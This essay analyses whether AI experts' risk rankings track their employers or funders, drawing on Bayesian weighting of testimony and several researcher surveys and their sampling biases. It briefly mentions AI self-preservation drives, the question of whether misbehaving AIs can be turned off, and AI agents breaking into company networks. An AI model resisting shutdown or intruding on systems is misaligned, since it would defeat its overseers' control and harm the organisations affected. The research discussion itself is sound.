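It is often hard to tell whether an expert's beliefs or affiliations came first. Guerrero (2021), in *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, asks whether people who know and care a lot about a subject should serve as jurors, and describes several ways of becoming such a person. One woman studies gun policy because a shooting paralysed her husband. A lung doctor turns against cigarettes after years of treating patients. A retired colonel who advises an arms company is harder to classify, because his career may have shaped his views on war or followed from them. Asking him might not settle it, because the causes of most of our beliefs are opaque even to us, according to Klement (2002) in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*.

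The bigger problem is that these careers are a selective sample. Reporters cover a famous scientist's resignation, but not the engineer who joined a lab with no opinion about extinction and gradually adopted colleagues' views. Hinton was also 75 and had sold a company, so he could ignore an employer's wishes more easily than a 26-year-old on a one-year grant. A critic could probably compile an equally good list of people whose opinions shifted soon after they took a job. Finding out which list is more typical would require comparing many people's views before and after they were hired.

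Even if beliefs always came first, that would rule out only the claim that companies and donors change people's minds, not the selection and composition effects that misled cardiologists about the heart drugs.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. For example, Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public. The tobacco industry was quick to mention this when Western countries later considered bans, according to the Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), but it has no bearing on whether smoking is harmful. Researchers can fairly accuse their critics of the same fallacy if those critics talk only about the researchers' grants.

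Klement explains that a belief's origin rarely shows that it is false. Suppose a politician supports gun control only because she learned from a study that she would otherwise lose the election. Whether gun control is a good policy doesn't depend on whether supporting it wins her votes or loses her donations. To show that a belief is probably false, one would have to trace it to a process that is wrong more often than right, which Klement calls "anti-reliable". Such processes are rare. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time, so it is unreliable but not anti-reliable. Believing whatever suits one's donor is presumably unreliable in the same way.

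The defence works when readers can check the argument for themselves. They don't need to know David Sacks's investments to see that two polls can't prove that charities turned Americans against AI. They can also look for mistakes in each step of Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing to superintelligence, whoever paid for it.

The case for judging arguments on their merits works much less well when the argument is itself about what experts believe. The 2023 statement on extinction risk was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so its persuasive force depended on who signed it. Someone who says that so many eminent people wouldn't have signed unless the danger was real is treating the danger as the best explanation of their belief. Klement considers it fair to answer this kind of argument with a rival explanation of the belief. If they signed because their funders and colleagues expected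 it, that would not show that AI is safe, but it would remove this reason for thinking AI dangerous.

Philosophers have long distinguished how someone arrived at a belief from what justifies it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) traces the wide acceptance of this distinction to a 1938 book by Hans Reichenbach, and asks whether critics who debunk a belief by telling its history are confusing the two. The two are hard to separate in expert testimony, because a listener who can't follow the evidence is justified in believing an expert only if the expert arrived at the belief in a sensible way.

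Outsiders can't check most risk rankings for themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls a statement "esoteric" if only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether it is true. The experts in the Delphi study wrote down reasons for their answers, but an outsider still can't tell from them whether 15 points for "catastrophic" should have been 5. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, complains that such figures come without evidence. Jones goes too far in saying that there is no evidence of AI improving itself. Anthropic states in its share prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s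 S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But an outsider would still have to trust Hubinger's judgement to conclude from this that the risk is more than 10%.

Goldman suggests some ways for outsiders to choose between experts. They can watch a debate and notice whether one side answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, although a polished speaker may do well without knowing more. Past predictions may be a better guide. Few people can calculate when the next eclipse will be, but anyone can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. However, nobody can build a record of predicting human extinction. Someone who foresaw that AI agents would break into company networks has earned some credit, but it is unclear how much that should increase our trust in their predictions about larger disasters.

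### How much a paid opinion is worth

When the listener does have to rely on testimony, probability theory gives a way to weigh it. Goldman uses Bayes' rule, under which the weight of someone's saying X is a ratio:

P(says X if X is true) ÷ P(says X if X is false)

Let X be the claim that AI systems escaping human control will kill more people this century than criminals using AI will. Suppose a listener starts out 20% confident in X, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by the weight gives the new odds. The probabilities below are invented.

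| Who says X | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Weight | Listener's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid advocate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Disinterested expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
| Someone speaking against their interest | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 60% |

The advocate is the most likely of the three to say X, so the listener learns least from hearing them say it. But the listener still becomes more confident in X. The advocate's statement would be no evidence only if they were equally likely to make it when X was false, and it would count against X only if they were more likely to make it then. The second case is possible, for instance if a company hires spokespeople only for its most dangerous products, but it is unusual. A speaker's interest in a claim normally makes their testimony weaker evidence for it, not evidence against it, so a reader who lowers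 their estimate of extinction risk because a funded researcher ranked it first has usually made a mistake.

The same figures imply that silence from people with a reason to keep quiet is poor evidence that they see no danger. If the paid advocate declines to say X, the weight is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, and the listener's confidence falls from 20% to about 6%. If the person with a reason to keep quiet says nothing, the weight is 0.7 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74, and confidence falls only to about 16%.

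Real figures of this kind are hard to get, but there is some evidence from medicine. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Suppose both groups tested equally good drugs, half the drugs were poor, and no report criticised a good one. Then the companies' reports failed to criticise 90% of the poor drugs, and the nonprofits' reports failed to criticise 24%. A report that found nothing wrong would be about 1.1 times as likely for a good drug as for a poor one if a company had sponsored it, and about 4 times as likely if a nonprofit had. The companies may have tested better drugs, though, which would narrow the gap.

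Interests other than money also lower the weight of an expert's opinion. Guerrero distinguishes narrow interests, such as one's own wealth and health, from broad ones, such as the good of humanity. An unpaid volunteer who has feared extinction since school, and would rank it first whatever the evidence, is as predictable as a paid advocate and tells the listener as little. So if researchers' beliefs came first, they didn't sell their opinions, but those opinions are no more informative. A sign that evidence could have changed their minds would help more. By that standard, Hinton's late change of mind makes his opinion more informative than a lifetime of consistency would. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as everyone else, so even the disinterested expert's 4 may be too high.

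Adding more experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Two disinterested experts who reached X separately have a combined weight of 16, enough to raise the listener from 20% to 80%. If the second expert is as likely to follow the first when X is false as when X is true, the combined weight stays at 4. Goldman concludes that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group that takes its opinions from a few leaders. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle about dependent experts isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement might still be evidence, for example if followers are good at choosing whom to follow, but that gives little reassurance when a single funder made the choice.

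### What counts as speaking against one's interest

American courts usually exclude hearsay, but they make an exception for some statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. Admitting a debt is a simple example because the speaker clearly stands to lose money. But it isn't clear whether an AI company loses anything by warning about AI.

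Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their risks, and leaving one out can lead to lawsuits, as Ortutay (2026) points out in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, so Anthropic had a reason to include the warning even though it might seem likely to lower the share price. The warning also fits the founders' letter, which says that they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) says that such warnings in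 general haven't hurt business, but that is hard to know, because nobody can say what Anthropic's shares would have sold for without the warning.

Withholding a product seems to cost a company more than writing a prospectus. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its model Mythos because of how well it could hack, and presumably lost sales. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports Altman's accusation. He runs a competitor, so the accusation should be discounted too, but it isn't absurd. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising.

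This uncertainty considerably lowers the weight of a warning. Suppose the listener thinks a warning is equally likely to hurt the speaker, as in the table, or to bring the speaker admiration and customers. In the second case, suppose the speaker would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real and 50% of the time if it weren't, for a weight of 1.6. Averaging the probabilities across the two cases gives a weight of 0.55 ÷ 0.275, or 2. That is half the weight of a disinterested expert's warning and a third of the weight of a warning clearly against the speaker's interest.

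Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better candidate, because the loss is easier to see. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to the prospectus, the dispute could drive away other customers. The refusal may have won Anthropic admirers, including engineers it wants to hire, but it is hard to believe the company expected to profit from it. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but much weaker evidence about how they rank the risk of extinction.

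## Do experts with different employers rank risks differently?

The accusations against donors, companies, universities and security agencies all assume that experts' rankings vary with who employs or funds them. To check this, researchers have to compare experts' answers by employer, and few have published such comparisons. Researchers who did so found a wide gap between people who work on AI safety and everyone else, but a much narrower one between people at companies and people at universities.

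### Researchers at companies and universities

O'Donovan and colleagues ran the largest survey of this kind, at University College London, from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to the preprint site arXiv since 2020, invited 99,516 of them and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 3,718 answered the question about the one thing that most worries them about AI. The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

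About 3% of the answers named existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this share was consistent between academia and industry, but doesn't give separate figures. If universities supplied 77% of the answers, the same share as in the whole sample, about 2,860 came from universities and at most 855 from companies, since the rest also include the public sector. With groups of that size, a gap of two percentage points or more would probably have shown up, so company researchers were almost certainly not twice as likely as academics to put existential risk first.

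This result counts against the accusation that companies play up catastrophe, since their staff would then be expected to rank extinction first. But "industry" here means any firm whose staff post papers, and probably few of these respondents worked at frontier labs. The extinction category is also narrow because it leaves out another 4% of answers about aligning or controlling AI, which many safety researchers would consider the same worry.

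Other worries did differ by sector. Company researchers named hype (7% vs. 4%) and jobs (9% vs. 7%) more often than university researchers did. Almost none of them named environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers. They were also more likely to say the public worries too much about AI's risks.

Critics of the companies would have predicted only some of these results. They would expect people whose employers run data centres and dislike regulation to show little concern about the environment and impatience with a worried public. But critics also say that companies steer attention away from jobs, and company researchers named jobs slightly more often than academics did. Worrying about hype doesn't obviously serve an AI company either. Copyright is a better test because the companies' interest is so clear. Among company researchers, 43% said that AI companies should train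 models only on text and images they have explicit permission to use, compared with 47% of academics. O'Donovan and colleagues did not consider that difference significant.

### Could these gaps be chance?

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two groups did not really differ. O'Donovan and colleagues report p = .00002 for three comparisons: hype by sector, the environment by sector, and privacy by whether people think AGI is inevitable. Comparisons with different group sizes and percentages would hardly ever give the same value to five decimal places, so at least two of the three figures are probably mistakes.

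A rough recalculation from the published percentages gives weaker but still fairly strong results. If all 855 non-university answers came from companies, p is about .0003 for hype and .0001 for the environment. For jobs, p is about .05, which is borderline. For the privacy comparison, which doesn't involve employers, p is about .0002.

The number of comparisons matters too. With 51 categories and the usual threshold of .05, two or three differences between companies and universities would look significant even if none were real. O'Donovan and colleagues looked at five sets of variables, so the full set of tests would produce about 13 false positives. They say they ran the tests selectively, so the true number is unclear. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about .001 for 51 tests. At that threshold, the differences for hype and the environment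 are still significant, but the difference for jobs is not. If only 600 of the answers came from companies, though, the p-values for hype and the environment would rise to slightly more than .001, and both would narrowly miss the threshold.

The environment result also depends on very few people. Only about 48 respondents named the environment, and if employers made no difference, about 11 of them would have worked outside universities.

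In the same survey, researchers' main worries differed more by gender and by whether they think AGI is inevitable than by whether they work for a company or a university. Hype was the main worry for 10% of those who doubt that AGI is inevitable and 2% of those who think it is. Existential risk and alignment was the main worry for 1% of the doubters and 5% of the others. Bias was the main worry for 8% of women and 4% of men. On a related question, which asked people to pick from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, researchers and the British public had the same top three answers: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

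### People who work on AI safety

The gap is much wider when safety researchers are counted separately. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts in 2024 or 2025. Most of the roughly 1,090 people Field emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Respondents described their current work as academic research, industry, or AI safety, and rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

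The table shows the average ratings for seven of the statements. To make the gaps comparable, it also gives them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers vary around the average.

| Statement | Safety | Academic | Industry | Gap, safety and academic (SD) | Gap, industry and academic (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
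| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
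| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Safety researchers disagree more than academics or people in industry with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Their average answer is 1.4 standard deviations below that of academics and 1.7 below that of people in industry. If answers followed a bell curve, the average safety researcher would disagree more than about 92% of academics. Across all nine statements, the average gap is 0.8 standard deviations between safety researchers and academics, and 0.2 between academics and people in industry.

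The safety researchers' nine averages probably come from only seven people, since all nine are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, for example). Most of these researchers came from one fellowship, ERA:AI in Cambridge, which also paid for the study. One more safety researcher who strongly agreed that the risks are overstated would have raised the group's average from 1.57 to 2.00, still far below the academics' 3.27. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. If answers varied as much within each group as in the whole sample, the true gap is probably between 0.8 and 2.6 points on the five-point scale.

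The same problem affects the narrow gap between industry and academics. The industry averages are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests the group had 14 people. With a group that small, the true average for industry could be a full point higher than for academics, or almost half a point lower. The London survey had much larger groups, so it is better evidence that people at companies and universities differ little, though it asked a different question.

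Field's categories also describe people's work, not their employers. A safety researcher at a university or a frontier lab could have ticked "AI safety researcher or professional". The survey therefore shows that people who work on safety disagree with everyone else, but not that employees of safety organisations do. This disagreement is unsurprising, since someone who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated is unlikely to make a career of preventing them.

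The groups agree about some things. Of the whole sample, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers were too few to account for that majority, and most other respondents shared the view. Yet 43% called those risks overstated, so some people must have agreed with both statements. They may think the risks are exaggerated but still deserve some attention. People in industry were the least likely to say that safety work wastes time, contrary to what critics of the companies would expect.

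### Does reading about the risks change the ratings?

Field also ran an experiment that randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose text was a dramatic account of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements again.

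Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading the texts, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Field concludes that experts hold robust worldviews that are hard to shift. That may be right, but only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per text, so only a large effect would have been detectable. Reading an extract for a few minutes is also very different from working for two years with colleagues who talk about extinction.

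Field also attributes the disagreement to many experts' unfamiliarity with the arguments. Of those surveyed, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. It would also appear if people who were already worried had read more about the subject. The safety researchers contribute to the correlation too, because they know the vocabulary and almost all deny that the risks are overstated.

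### Disagreeing about capability or about danger

Two people can rate a risk differently because they disagree about how powerful AI will become, how dangerous powerful AI would be, or both. Suppose a lab researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will be able to do AI research on its own by 2035, and an academic thinks there is a 20% chance. Both think such a system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The lab researcher's overall estimate is then 8% and the academic's is 2%, even though they agree about how dangerous the system would be. If employers mostly affect beliefs about how powerful AI will become, it is misleading to say that they affect attitudes to risk.

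Interviews suggest that much of the disagreement between frontier labs and universities is about AI's capabilities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, and whether this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last.

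Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research. Academics were more divided, and several saw obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Academics also made up most of those who were not very concerned about the risks. They often gave the same technical reasons, and were less worried largely because they did not expect the technology to work as well.

The groups had fairly similar priorities. Of the 25, 20 said that automating AI research was one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. At least four of the nine academics must have said so, even if the other five people were all academics. The lab researchers also differed among themselves, and one argued that change would be gradual, with no sudden moment when someone gets the automation working.

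The sample is a poor guide to how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because they had written about AI that improves itself or because another participant had recommended them. Such people presumably take the subject more seriously than most. The MATS training programme paid for the study and supplied some of the contacts. The interviewers used the AI model Claude to classify each person's position from the transcripts, and in the example instructions they published, they told Claude which type of organisation the person belonged to. If they did this for every question, Claude may have read ambiguous answers as more typical of a lab or a university than they were.

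The interviews also suggest other explanations for the gap. One lab researcher said that academics feel they can't discuss these scenarios for fear of losing funding, and a PhD student said that people who discuss them risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Pressure at universities may therefore make some academics sound more sceptical than they are. Participants also said that scepticism about an intelligence explosion was widespread in China, Germany and Britain, in contrast to Silicon Valley. Much of the frontier AI industry is in Silicon Valley, so the gap between labs and universities may partly reflect location rather than employer.

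### Anthropic's staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, found the same pattern between staff at Anthropic, a frontier lab, and American adults. Both groups answered mostly the same questions, with 1,334 responses from staff and 10,980 from the public. Staff answered from 9 to 12 August 2026 and the public from 11 to 23 August, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

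The groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations of its future. Among staff, 91% thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of American workers said the same of their own jobs. Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into an economic model. The median staff member's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the median member of the public's implied 5.4%, PyTorchKR reports.

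The survey's only finding about a risk concerned unemployment. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. So the two groups seem to reason similarly about how automation affects jobs, though they disagree about how much automation is coming. If the same is true of other risks, lab employees might rank extinction higher than outsiders do only because they expect AI to do more. But Sacher and colleagues did not ask about extinction, and unemployment may differ from other risks because people have already experienced it.

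The comparison has other limits. The staff came from every department, so many of them are not AI experts, and they differ from the public in education, income and much else. Their own employer also ran the poll they answered. The public could answer "don't know", and the analysis left out the 12% to 21% who did so on each question. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. None of this is likely to explain a gap of 52 percentage points. Opinions can shift quickly, though. When the pollsters asked another 7,613 American adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%.

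Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that 64% feared job losses from AI and 56% feared that people would come to depend on it for thinking. If Anthropic asked its staff about the same fears and published the results, readers could compare what the two groups worry about as well as what they expect.

People who worry about AI don't always think highly of its current abilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, and its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey (METR, 2026). METR suspects its staff had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The survey covers present usefulness rather than future danger, but it shows that expectations can vary a lot between organisations that work closely with advanced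 AI.

These results also show why "industry" is too broad a category. In Field's survey, the 14 people from industry were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. In the interviews, frontier-lab researchers took the prospect of AI improving itself more seriously than academics did. These findings can both be true because "industry" includes both an engineer who adds a chatbot to a bank's website and a scientist who trains the underlying model. If these two groups differ from academics in opposite directions, a survey that combines them could find no difference between companies and universities.

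### Who funds the respondents

None of these surveys compares people by who funds them. Doctoral students funded by Coefficient Giving, a government or Microsoft would all count as "university" in the London survey. Yet the critics of philanthropy mostly accuse donors of influencing such people through grants. A small gap between companies and universities therefore doesn't refute the critics, because the difference they allege could be between university researchers with different funders.

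Other surveys of AI researchers focus on different comparisons. O'Donovan and colleagues describe one by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025), who grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they see the technology's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, saw both as high, compared with 21.2% of the public. Bao and colleagues then looked at whether such views were linked to political ideology, deference to scientific authority and news consumption. O'Donovan and colleagues mention no comparison by employer or funder. They also describe a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, again mainly as a comparison with the public, which found that both groups wanted more regulation.

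To settle whether affiliation predicts priorities, a survey would have to ask everyone to rank the same list of risks, for instance by dividing 100 points among them according to how much effort each deserves. It would need separate questions about what people expect AI to be able to do by a given year and how dangerous it would be if it could. It would also have to separate frontier labs from other companies and ask who had paid each person's salary and research costs over the past five years. The groups would have to be much larger than Field's. Detecting a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, about the size of the gap between industry and academics on catastrophic risks, takes roughly 250 people in each group.

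The most informative comparison would be between people who do the same work for different funders, such as alignment researchers with government grants, those with Coefficient grants and those on a frontier lab's payroll. If all three groups ranked the risks alike, the wide gap in Field's survey would reflect what people work on, and knowing who paid them would add little. If Coefficient's grantees ranked extinction much higher than the other two groups did, funding would predict priorities even within a specialty. The same test could compare discrimination researchers funded by the Humanity AI foundations with those who receive public money.

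## How recruitment decides which affiliations are counted

A panel's average depends on who sits on it. In Field's survey, safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 out of 5 to the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, and academics gave 3.27. A panel with one safety researcher for every nine academics would average 3.10, which is slight agreement, while a panel with equal numbers of each would average 2.42, which is disagreement. A journalist could report opposite findings about "AI experts" from the two panels, even though the average view within each group was the same.

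### How a panel tilts

A *sampling frame* is the list or channel from which survey organisers draw participants. A list of machine learning conference authors leaves out most lawyers who study automated benefit decisions, and a staff list from institutes that study existential risk omits nearly everyone who thinks the risk is too small to devote a career to. Even organisers who contact every current expert will miss people who left the field for lack of a grant, so any composition effect also affects the survey's results.

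In *snowball recruitment*, participants suggest colleagues, who may suggest others. This can reach people the organisers had never heard of, but people mostly know others who think as they do. Suppose two camps are equally large, 70% of the first participants belong to one of them, and everyone draws 80% of their suggestions from their own camp. The over-represented camp will make up 62% of the first round of suggestions and 57% of the second. The imbalance shrinks each round, but a study that stops after one round keeps more than half of it. If everyone suggests only people from their own camp, it doesn't shrink at all. AI ethics and AI safety may be close to this case, since most papers in each field never cite work from the other.

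*Self-nomination* means that people put themselves forward, usually through a public form. A long survey about AI risks will mostly attract people who think AI risks matter. *Non-response* can have a similar effect, because even when organisers choose whom to invite, invitees choose whether to answer. It skews the sample if people decline because they find the subject silly or their employer discourages them from answering, but not if they decline because they are on holiday.

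### Five people from one institute

Two small 2021 surveys of people who study long-term risks from AI show how much a single employer can matter. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found, ran one of them. It went to researchers at six organisations, including MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and to some who had recently left OpenAI. The other went to four of the same six organisations and a longer list of smaller ones.

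In the MIRI employee's survey, 44 people estimated the chance that AI systems will ruin most of humanity's potential by not doing what their operators want. Their mean estimate was 40% and the median was 30%. In the other survey, 75 people estimated the chance of existential catastrophe from AI, with a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. That question also covered deliberate misuse, so the estimates should have been higher than in the MIRI employee's survey.

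MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in the first survey and 1 of 43 in the second. Those five averaged 80%. Without them, the first survey's mean falls from 40% to about 35%, so they account for roughly 5 points of the 17-percentage-point gap between the surveys. There may have been other MIRI staff among the 17 people who gave no affiliation, who averaged 45%. The 22 who named another employer averaged 28%, fairly close to the second survey's 23%.

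Recruitment probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The second survey asked people to choose from a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have nudged them towards low answers. But a reader who saw only the two headline figures wouldn't know that one institute's staff had raised one of them.

### Forecasters and specialists

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, with several groups of experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among 15 experts on existential risk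 in general. The highest median is more than twelve times the lowest, so the tournament's estimate depends heavily on which group is counted.

With only 15 people in the last group, the 95% confidence interval for its median runs from 1.9% to 14%. The intervals for the three expert groups overlap, so the groups may not really differ.

These medians don't separate experts with ties to effective altruism from the rest. Recalculating them without those experts would show how much the results depend on that group. But a lower median wouldn't prove that those experts were biased, because leaving them out might also remove many of the people who had studied the question longest.

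*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month. Economists may know little about how to train a model, but they are less likely to depend on AI safety donors or a lab for their careers. Surveying the same people repeatedly also helps, because if most of them stay, a change in the average can't come from a change in who was invited.

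In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The two groups were much closer on this than the tournament's groups were on extinction. Experts and superforecasters may agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about the danger, or the newer panel may contain a different sort of expert.

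One question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of "rapid" AI progress best matched reality. If lab staff are more willing than economists to call progress rapid, the correct prediction depends partly on how many of each are on the panel. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the scenario a 23% chance of happening by 2030. It corrected its report after readers of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that panellists had been answering a different question.

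### The Delphi panel

Saeri and colleagues recruited their 272 experts in four ways. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public self-nomination form, and approached people through professional networks. They could track replies only for the first two. Of the 826 people they invited through those two, 163 (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272, the other 109, or 40% of the panel, came through the form or the networks. That part of the panel has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw those invitations and ignored them.

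To qualify, experts needed either two years in a relevant role (for instance at an AI lab, a safety organisation, a government agency or a university) or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. All but three met the first condition. The rule excludes people who know nothing about the subject, but also computer scientists who looked at AI risk for a month, decided it was exaggerated and returned to their own work.

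The panel's ranking by expected severity was very close at the top. Three risks tied at 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities (such as AI systems that can deceive people or design weapons), competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. About 80 experts listed power centralisation among their fields. Two more who rated it 4.5 would have lifted it from fourth place to roughly level with the top three, so very little can be concluded from the order of the top five.

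The ranking also combines the answers of different groups, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For example, 163 people claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency, but only 34 did in environmental harm. People often specialise in a risk because it worries them, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially concerned about their own subject. Exaggeration would raise the scores, but it would change the order only if some groups exaggerated more than others. The environmental specialists put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 12%, even with practical countermeasures, which matches the figure from the 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks. In the London survey, only about 1% of AI researchers named the environment as their main worry. The questions differed, but this suggests that the environmental specialists may be unusually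 alarmed.

When everyone could choose three top concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first (27%), followed by power centralisation (24%) and disinformation (22%). This ranking avoids the problem of specialists, but it still depends on who joined the panel. The published percentages fit a group of 213 people better than the full 272, so the answers probably come from those who stayed until the last round.

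Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more concerned than experts in general. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But they say the panel's estimates are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows for almost a tenfold difference.

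### Who employs the Delphi experts

The study's supplement gives the type of organisation for 227 of the 272 experts. Universities employed 102 of them (45%), other research organisations 54, companies other than frontier labs 30, governments 12, frontier labs 9 (4%) and other types of organisation 20. About a fifth of the paper's 188 authors, many of whom sat on the panel, describe themselves as "independent". That could mean a consultant, a researcher living on a foundation grant, or an employee who prefers not to name the company.

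Saeri and colleagues don't report how ratings varied by employer. Their data are public, but the panel included only nine frontier lab employees, too few to show much about how people at those labs rate risks. If those nine chose their fields at the same rate as everyone else, about four of them rated dangerous capabilities and about one rated environmental harm.

The study's funder, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, also employs two of the authors. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, says that the panel included risk and governance practitioners from financial services. Even if both bank employees took part, two people could hardly shift the average of a large group. The bank had more opportunity to influence the results when it reviewed the design, but there is no sign that it tilted the study. The severity scale counts a million deaths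 or a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. The researchers adapted the scale from earlier work and raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test. This made it harder for financial losses alone to count as a catastrophe, although a bank might be expected to care about them.

### Authors at six venues

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, recruited more simply, from a known list. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, every author it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). It offered them $50 each, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. There was no public form, and the organisers didn't ask participants to nominate others.

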